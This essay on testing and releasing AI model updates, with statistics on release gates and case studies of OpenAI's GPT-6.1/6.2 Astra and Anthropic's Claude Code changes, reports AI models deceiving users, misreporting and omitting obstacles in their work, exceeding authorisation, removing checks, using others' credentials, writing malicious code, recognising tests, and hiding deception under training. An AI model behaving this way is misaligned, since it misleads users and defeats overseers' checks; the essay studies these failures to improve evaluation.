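Quality can still fall over a series of approved updates. With 4,900 tasks per candidate and a 2-point margin, an update that is truly 1 point worse passes about a third of the time, and three such updates would make the product 3 points worse. This is another reason to keep an older version in the comparison.

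Adding more tasks of the same kind to a test doesn't help if the test misses the relevant work. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep Claude Code brief and found no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that even one in a thousand tasks would be too many, and a test with no failures gives little evidence that they are rarer than that. If a candidate fails on a share *r* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A candidate with a 1% failure rate would therefore get through 300 trials without failing about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>), so 300 trials with no failures are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. More generally, the upper limit after *n* trials with no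 failures is about 3/*n*, so showing that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

B made one forbidden edit in 200 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of more than 2%. To show that the true rate is below the 1% standard, the company would need 300 tasks with no forbidden edits, or about 470 with one. Whoever sets a standard has to say whether it applies to the observed rate or to the upper limit. Applying it to the upper limit makes small tests much harder to pass.

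A score of zero also applies only to the situations in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. But Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in an environment similar to those involved in that summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, and saw it write malicious code and attempt social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The improvement over Sol on OpenAI's test is far too large to be luck, but it didn't carry over to every similar environment.

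OpenAI also looks directly for rare failures by giving other agents a large computing budget to change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These searches have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The searches show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the searching agents choose the conditions.

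To detect failures that occur in well under 1% of tasks, a company will often have to release a system gradually and watch for them. If 1% of a coding assistant's users give it 10,000 tasks a day, the company has 30,000 tasks to check after three days. This only helps if someone can recognise the failures in the logs and the company is willing to stop the rollout when they appear.

### Repeated attempts at a gate

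A release gate gets weaker each time the company tries again. Suppose the gate consists of 230 tasks, and a candidate passes if it makes no forbidden edits. A bad candidate, which makes such an edit on 1% of tasks, has about a 10% chance of passing. If it fails, the engineers might change a few words in the prompt and try again with new tasks. If the change makes no real difference, the chance that the candidate passes at least once in ten independent attempts is

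1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

A good candidate, which makes a forbidden edit on only one task in 2,000, passes about 90% of the time. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are good and 50 are bad. If each gets one attempt, 45 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so 10% of the approved candidates are bad. If each gets up to ten attempts, practically all the good ones pass, along with about 33 bad ones, and the bad share rises to 39%.

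The simplest protection is to record every attempt and judge the candidate on all of them together. Ten attempts add up to 2,300 tasks, in which the bad candidate would make about 23 forbidden edits. The company could also make each attempt harder to pass by requiring 460 tasks without a forbidden edit. That would lower a bad candidate's chance of passing to about 1% per attempt, which keeps its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts to about 10%.

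Reusing the same tasks reduces the effect of chance on test scores but raises the risk of overfitting, so a company needs a steady supply of new ones. Zhong and colleagues describe a system at Webex that turns problems in live use into new test cases. From 2,178 meetings in one month, their rule selected 254 with poor transcripts and a lot of noise as candidates.

### Filtering and training against a test

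Retrying does less harm if the company discards each failed candidate and trains a new one from scratch. Half of the new candidates are good, as before, so 10% of those that pass are bad, no matter how many the company trains. This is the main argument for using a misalignment test, which looks for deception or disregard of instructions, only as a filter.

Training against the test is riskier than filtering because it rewards a model for passing, which the model can do either by behaving better or by hiding its misbehaviour. Suppose the training raises a bad candidate's chance of passing from 10% to 80%. If it fixes none of the bad candidates, 47% of those that pass will be bad. To do as well as filtering in this example, training would have to turn about 78% of the bad candidates into good ones. That is possible. If a model breaks an instruction because it has misunderstood it, a few hundred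 corrected examples might fix the problem, and discarding the model would waste an expensive training run. Training is a worse choice for deception, because a model that has learned to hide its deception can get the same test result as one that has stopped deceiving.

Filtering helps only if the company can produce good candidates. If its training process yields only bad ones, every candidate that passes will be bad, and trying again just delays releasing one.

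A test also becomes weaker evidence when people learn from each failure. A team that reads the failed cases, writes training data to match and tests again is training against the test by hand, though usually with less pressure than an automatic procedure would apply. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is a sensible way to catch problems early, but after many such changes the run is no longer an independent sample, so the company needs another test that played no part in those decisions.

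Even a test used only to approve or stop a release can fail if the model recognises it. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi argues that tests are becoming more misleading, so an unchanged score means that a company is losing ground.

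OpenAI has some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. It studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what it expected. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. This suggests that such a test can rank candidate models even when its scores don't predict how often they will misbehave in real use, though the study covers only one kind of behaviour and OpenAI was assessing its own tests.

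### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

In May 2025, after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could stop a launch, even if the evidence came from imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This policy combined minimum standards with something close to an expert veto. The company also planned to try some versions on volunteers before launch, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

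In April 2026, after the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic made promises that deal more with how a change reaches users. It said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and remove lines one at a time to see what each does. It also promised even broader tests, a soak period (a trial before wider release) and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the assistant less intelligent.

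These measures address the failures Anthropic described, but the company gave no details that would let outsiders check them, such as how long a soak period lasts or how large a decline would stop a rollout. A few months without a similar scandal would be weak evidence that Anthropic had kept its word, because even its own staff found it hard to distinguish faults like these from normal variation in feedback. OpenAI's promise has been tested more publicly.

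### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on internal tests in which the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking first.

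NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task got hard. OpenAI still seems to have applied a minimum standard, since Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what work it had done. Under a weighted sum, the model's greater persistence might have made up for these failures.

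This is good evidence that OpenAI will stop a release over behaviour, and over carefulness in particular. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep the hardest part of its 2025 promise, which was to trust testers' unease even when the numbers looked good, because internal tests had already found the problem. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, and might have been more lenient without it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due the same week and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

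OpenAI has also tested smaller updates for careless behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October update to those two models, has sections on hallucination, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. In 2025, by its own account, the company had published too little about what such updates changed. The report does not show that a bad result would have stopped the update.

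GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved 6.1. OpenAI promoted it partly on efficiency. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

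According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is similar to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back 6.1. A user who isn't told about an obstacle may believe that the work is finished, so this is a loss of care in a model that OpenAI sells on quality and efficiency.

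This doesn't mean OpenAI broke its promise. GPT-6.2 may omit obstacles less often than 6.1 did and still meet the minimum standard. OpenAI also disclosed the decline, and it adjusted how both models handle high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to trick. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of exploiting the grader, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. But OpenAI's announcements about 6.1 mention a standard without giving a number, so outsiders can't tell whether 6.2 met the same one.

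It would also help to know how many versions OpenAI tested in those seven weeks. Asianet Newsable reports that the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 by further training the base of 6.1. If 6.2 was built this way, its approval is weaker evidence than if a newly trained model had passed on its first try, unless OpenAI tested 6.2 with tests it hadn't used to guide the repairs.

### Vetoes and delay

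Many engineers would object that giving testers a veto is arbitrary. Two testers may disagree about whether an assistant is too eager, and neither may be able to say what would satisfy them. Evidence on human judgement partly supports this objection. METR found project maintainers inconsistent, and Microsoft's staff often misjudged which ideas would improve a product. A veto is also slow, and delay prolongs harm if the new version fixes a fault that is hurting people now.

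The effect of testers' objections depends heavily on what the company does next. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate releases would do serious harm, and that testers object to 6 of those and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. If each objection permanently stops a release, the company loses 18 good updates to avoid 6 harmful ones. If each objection instead leads to a one-week investigation that settles the matter correctly, the delays total 24 weeks, or four weeks for each harmful release avoided. That much delay is well worth accepting when an update might encourage people to stop taking their medication, but not when it only adds a new set of fonts.

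Testers who object to a release should have to give examples of what worries them, and the company should have a fixed time to turn those examples into a test. For the GPT-4o update, staff could have written a few hundred messages in which people propose bad ideas, and counted how often the old and new versions encouraged them. If the new version did no worse, the release could go ahead. If the test was inconclusive, someone outside the team that wants the launch should decide and record the reason. After a year, the company could compare the objections with what happened to the versions it released anyway, and see which testers' concerns would have justified a week's delay.

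When a version is already causing harm, developers shouldn't need a tester's approval to return to an earlier one that passed the same checks. A new version meant to fix the fault is still a new candidate, and testers may have good reason to stop it.

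## Making the winner the default

After approving a version, the company can offer it as an option or make it the default, the version people get unless they choose another. This choice affects how many people use it and can matter more than the approval, because most people never change a default.

### How one choice spreads

ChatGPT's usage figures from 2025 suggest how much a default matters. After OpenAI introduced its router that August, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and The Decoder reports that it rose from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The router launched with GPT-5, so curiosity about a new model may explain some of the increase. Still, most people who used reasoning models under the router had probably never picked one themselves.

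Suppose people give a coding assistant 10 million tasks a day, and 90% of them run on the default model. If a new default fails 3 percentage points more often than the old one, the switch adds 9,000,000 × 0.03 = 270,000 failures a day, or almost 1.9 million a week.

The benefits grow with scale as fast as the failures do. If the new default also saves 20 seconds per task, its users save 50,000 hours a day, or about 11 minutes for each extra failure. That ratio would be the same for an assistant with 10,000 tasks a day, so the same version is better at either scale, but more testing is worthwhile at the larger one. The smaller assistant would add only 270 failures a day, so its owner might reasonably skip a month of testing that the larger company should pay for.

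People who use the default also supply most of the feedback for the next decision. Users who left because the assistant was careless no longer rate it. Others have switched to a slower, more careful setting, often because their work is hard, and those harder tasks can make the careful setting look worse than it is.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall success |
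|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast default | 95% | 60% | 10% | 91.5% |
| Careful option | 97% | 75% | 70% | 81.6% |

In this invented example, the careful setting does better on both kinds of task but looks ten points worse overall. A company that compared the two settings using ordinary usage records would wrongly conclude that the careful one is worse. To avoid this, it would need to assign users to the settings at random, or at least compare similar tasks.

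The default is also the version that the next candidate has to beat. In the earlier study of small coding agents, a new version could take at most 1.2 times as long as the old one. Under that rule, if assistant B were the default, with its typical time of seven minutes, a successor could take up to 8.4 minutes. With A as the default, at four minutes, the limit would be 4.8 minutes, so B could not replace A however much better its work was.

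### Small losses that add up

A company might approve any release that is at most 1 percentage point worse than the current default, as long as it brings some other benefit. If the first version succeeds on 90% of tasks and each of the next five releases is 1 point worse than the one it replaces, the fifth succeeds on 85%. Every release has passed, but users now see 15 failures per 100 tasks instead of 10.

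A second comparison, with a fixed reference, would catch this. If the company also rejects any version that scores more than 2 points below the best one it has released, it stops the third release, which scores 87%. It has to retest the reference version on the current tasks each time, because scores from different sets of tasks aren't comparable.

Frequent releases give small losses more chances to add up. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, free users had five default models in ten months: GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant in May, GPT-5.6 Luna in August and GPT-6 Luna in October. OpenAI also made at least five updates in total to the first three, usually to change their tone or style.

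A new default can still be better overall than the one it replaced. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant on internal tests in finance, medicine and law. A gain that large on something the company tests would outweigh several small losses. Drift is more of a danger for habits that nobody tests, such as asking before taking a risky step.

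A company can also shorten a model's thinking time over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. On 3 February it again shortened Standard slightly, "based on testing". OpenAI didn't say how large either cut was or how it affected the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the two cuts together made a noticeable difference.

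The January change also mistakenly shortened thinking time in Extended, the setting for people who want more thought. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. Until then, users who had deliberately switched from the default got less thinking than they had chosen.

Users have trouble checking for drift themselves because OpenAI generally removes a model from ChatGPT 90 days after releasing its successor. Someone who suspects that answers have got worse since the spring usually can't ask the spring model the same question in the app.

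### Claude Code in March and April 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. On 4 March it lowered the default to medium, accepting slightly lower intelligence in its tests for much shorter delays, and explained why in a message inside the product.

The effort setting directly affects how careful the model is. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the setting controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, the model is more likely to ask for context than to use tokens finding it. More questions can therefore be a sign of less care if the answers were in files the model could have read.

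Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a control for changing the effort level, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword users can type to request more thinking. Most users stayed on medium effort anyway. Some may have been content with it, and others may have ignored the notices or not known which setting suited their work.

In a 6 March post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that users could change the setting at any time and that their choice would persist. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Cowork or the desktop version of Claude.

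After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April, 34 days after making it, and called it the wrong trade-off. Its tests had correctly shown that medium effort was less capable, but it had underestimated how much users would mind. A small average loss can also include a large loss for a few people. If 90% of test tasks are easy and lose nothing, while the other 10% lose 20 points, the average falls by only 2 points. A programmer who does mostly hard tasks would lose nearly 20. Anthropic didn't publish a breakdown, so this is only one possible explanation for the complaints.

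The best-known outside evidence is an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before a change to editing sooner, and made more mistakes. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that violations of her team's stop hook rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. In these cases, Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need.

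This is a fair description of less careful work, but it doesn't establish that the new default caused it. The shift seems to have begun before 4 March. In early February, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason about each step. Cherny also replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it.

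Some failures had another cause. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, examined five sessions from another user and found that all had run at high effort. Claude had invented details such as a version number and a list of software packages on turns where adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning, but was correct on turns with deep reasoning. A company that looked only at the average amount of thinking per session could easily miss this kind of fault.

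Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened the product to conserve it. Anthropic denied this, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Axios also mentions a theory that people had got used to the assistant and started noticing its flaws. That may have added to the complaints, but it can't fully explain them, because Anthropic confirmed that three changes had made the product worse.

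Anthropic's second mistaken choice was the word limit. It was preparing to release Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor, and wanted to reduce the number of tokens. The new instruction limited text between tool uses to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of tests, so it released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

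A broader evaluation later revealed the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. One of many evaluations may show a drop by chance, but that is less likely when the drop appears in two models. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so there is some reason to expect a strict limit on length to do harm.

The bug that kept erasing Claude's earlier reasoning after a long break was a different kind of failure, because nobody had chosen the version with the bug over a more reliable one. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product, and engineers took over a week to find its cause. A better way to compare the quality of candidates wouldn't have prevented it, but testing long sessions with a break in the middle might have.

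| Change | In force | What tests showed before release | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay | Choice that gave too little weight to quality |
| Clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No problem | Bug |
| Word limits | 16 to 20 April | No decline | Choice based on too narrow a set of tests |

Anthropic did more than restore its earlier default effort setting. By late April, Opus 4.7 ran by default at xhigh, a level above high, and all other models ran at high. A month later, Anthropic (2026) made Opus 4.8 the default model on several plans, at high effort. Effort levels may mean different things for different models, so the change from xhigh to high wasn't necessarily a reduction.

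### ChatGPT's router in December 2025

The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes early complaints, in August 2025, that OpenAI's router was opaque and did not always pick the most capable version of GPT-5. Some people suspected that it was sending costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon let users choose a mode themselves.

On 11 December, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for users on the Free and Go plans. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu. The company said it made the change because these users preferred the standard chat and, according to its release notes, because it wanted "to maximize choice". It also said that the router might return for free users once the technology had improved.

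A third possible reason is the loss of daily active users that WIRED's unnamed source described, and a fourth is cost. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money, and the router had made free users more expensive to serve. All four reasons could be true at once. The appeal to choice is the weakest, because less than 1% of free users had chosen reasoning models before the router began selecting them automatically.

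If the source is right, a fall in daily users shows that some people disliked the wait, but not whether the slower answers were better. Someone who gives up after a minute never sees the answer, and someone who gets a quick wrong answer may come back the next day without knowing it was wrong.

The router had also been part of OpenAI's protection for people in distress. In September 2025, Nick Turley wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch sensitive conversations to a model designed to handle them with extra care. About a week later, OpenAI announced that an update had made GPT-5 Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking at these conversations. The company began sending such conversations to Instant, unless the user was already on a reasoning model, so that people would get help sooner.

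In December, OpenAI defended removing the router by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. The right way to justify such a change is to show that the fast model does as well on the particular job. But the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and fast models may not do as well on other kinds of hard questions.

Paying customers kept the router for another nine months. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users too, except for safety. At the end of October, Free and Go users had GPT-6 Luna, and Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users had GPT-6 Sol. Android Authority described the previous Luna model as lightweight and focused on speed. Since August, free users have also had a Think button for harder questions.

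### When a fast default is the better one

The simplest argument for making a fast model the default is that most questions are easy. Suppose that ten out of 100 questions are hard, and that a reasoning model takes an extra minute on every question and prevents three failures, all on hard questions. If a company makes the reasoning model the default, its users wait an extra 100 minutes in total to prevent three failures, or about 33 minutes for each. For casual questions, preventing a failure isn't worth that much waiting.

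A perfect router would send only the ten hard questions to the reasoning model. It would prevent the same three failures with ten minutes of waiting, or a little over three minutes per failure. A mediocre router might also send ten questions, only five of them hard. It would prevent 1.5 failures on average, at almost seven minutes each, which is still far less waiting per failure than slowing down every answer. If the company relies on a button instead and people press it for one question in 100, the button prevents at most 0.3 failures.

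The case against OpenAI's decision is therefore stronger if its router was good at finding hard questions. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how good it was. The Decoder argues that the company should have taught people that slower answers are often better. That might help a little, but when Anthropic showed notices to programmers, who presumably know more about software settings than most people, the majority still kept the default.

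Cheap default models also let more people use the product. In July 2026, ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.5 Instant got a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default in August, it also removed the limit on text chats. A slower, more expensive default would probably have needed a limit, and some people would have gotten worse answers after reaching it.

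A fast model can still be more accurate than the default it replaces. Luna gave 62% fewer answers with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default. GPT-5.6 Sol, the slower alternative for paying users, gave 68% fewer. For every 100 answers with errors from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would give about 38 and Sol about 32, so free users would get roughly a fifth more of them than paying users. That seems acceptable for a free product, though less so for the medical and legal questions that OpenAI used in this test.

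GPT-6 may make the choice less stark, because it can start answering while it continues to think or use tools, then add what it finds. But people may act on the first part and never see a correction, so OpenAI would need to check how often the later part contradicts the earlier one.

Some companies set defaults according to what most users already choose. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped asking for permission each time ChatGPT used newly connected health data, unless the user had stricter settings or the action was sensitive. It said that more than 70% of users with such data had already chosen this. The change saves them a tedious question, but fewer than 30% had not chosen it, and new users who also want to be asked now have to find the setting. Majority preference is a poor reason for a default that exposes somebody's medical records if it is wrong for them, though it is good enough when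 the wrong default causes only a small annoyance.

Coding assistants and chatbots may need different defaults. Claude Code's users often give it work with many steps, where one unread file can spoil all the later ones, and they pushed Anthropic to have the model think more. ChatGPT's free users often want to look up a recipe or a date. A company with both kinds of customer could set the default according to the task, or ask new users once what they mostly plan to do.

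### What to watch and when to go back

After a release, the company should leave a small random group of users on the old version. Without that group, it can't easily tell whether the assistant got worse or the month's tasks got harder. By the earlier formula, reviewers need about 2,200 tasks from each version to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point drop. An assistant that handles 10 million tasks a day provides plenty to sample, so the main constraint is the reviewers' time.

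The company also has to look at parts of its traffic separately. A fault that affects 5% of sessions and makes them fail 20 percentage points more often raises the overall failure rate by only 1 percentage point, which is easy to miss. Anthropic had this problem because its three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Each task's record should include the model, effort level, prompt and software version. An engineer could then compare sessions that had resumed after a break with those that had not.

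For a coding assistant, useful things to count include edits that users undo, instructions they have to repeat, files the assistant reads before its first edit, false claims of success, and changes users make to their settings. For example, if many users raise the effort level the day after a release, something may be wrong, but if few do, that is only weak evidence that users are satisfied.

Automatic monitoring works well for things that software can count. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve response length. Carelessness is harder to detect automatically, which is one reason to read a sample of logs every week, not just after complaints.

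Monitoring should include the settings people choose for themselves. OpenAI could probably have caught the accidental cut to Extended within a day by measuring how long the model thought at each setting before and after the January change.

The company should also decide before the release what evidence would make it go back. It doesn't need proof. In the earlier example, the new default saves 50,000 hours a day but may cause 270,000 extra failures. Suppose each failure costs a user one hour. If *p* is the probability that the extra failures are real, restoring the old default prevents an expected loss of *p* × 270,000 hours a day and gives up 50,000 hours of savings. The company should therefore go back when

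*p* > 50,000 / 270,000 ≈ 19%.

At that point, the complaints would still probably be mistaken. Waiting for 95% confidence before returning to the old version would be far too cautious, because that version is known to work and the company can release the new one again in a week if the investigation finds no problem. If each failure wasted only 15 minutes, the extra failures would add up to 67,500 hours a day, and the threshold would rise to about 74%.

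When the evidence is unclear, the company can restore the old default for a random half of its users. This halves the possible harm and allows a fair comparison of the two defaults within days. The company should not override a setting that a user has chosen, and it should tell everyone else what has changed, since people who know about a change can describe its effects more accurately.

Settings and prompts are easy to reverse. Willison (2026) points out that Claude's models weren't to blame for the trouble in March and April, so Anthropic could fix it without training anything. Going back to an older model takes more work and may bring back old faults, as when OpenAI replaced HH with GG, which still flattered users. A company should keep the old version ready to run for at least as long as mistakes usually take to surface, so a week is too short for code that fails a month after somebody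 changes it.
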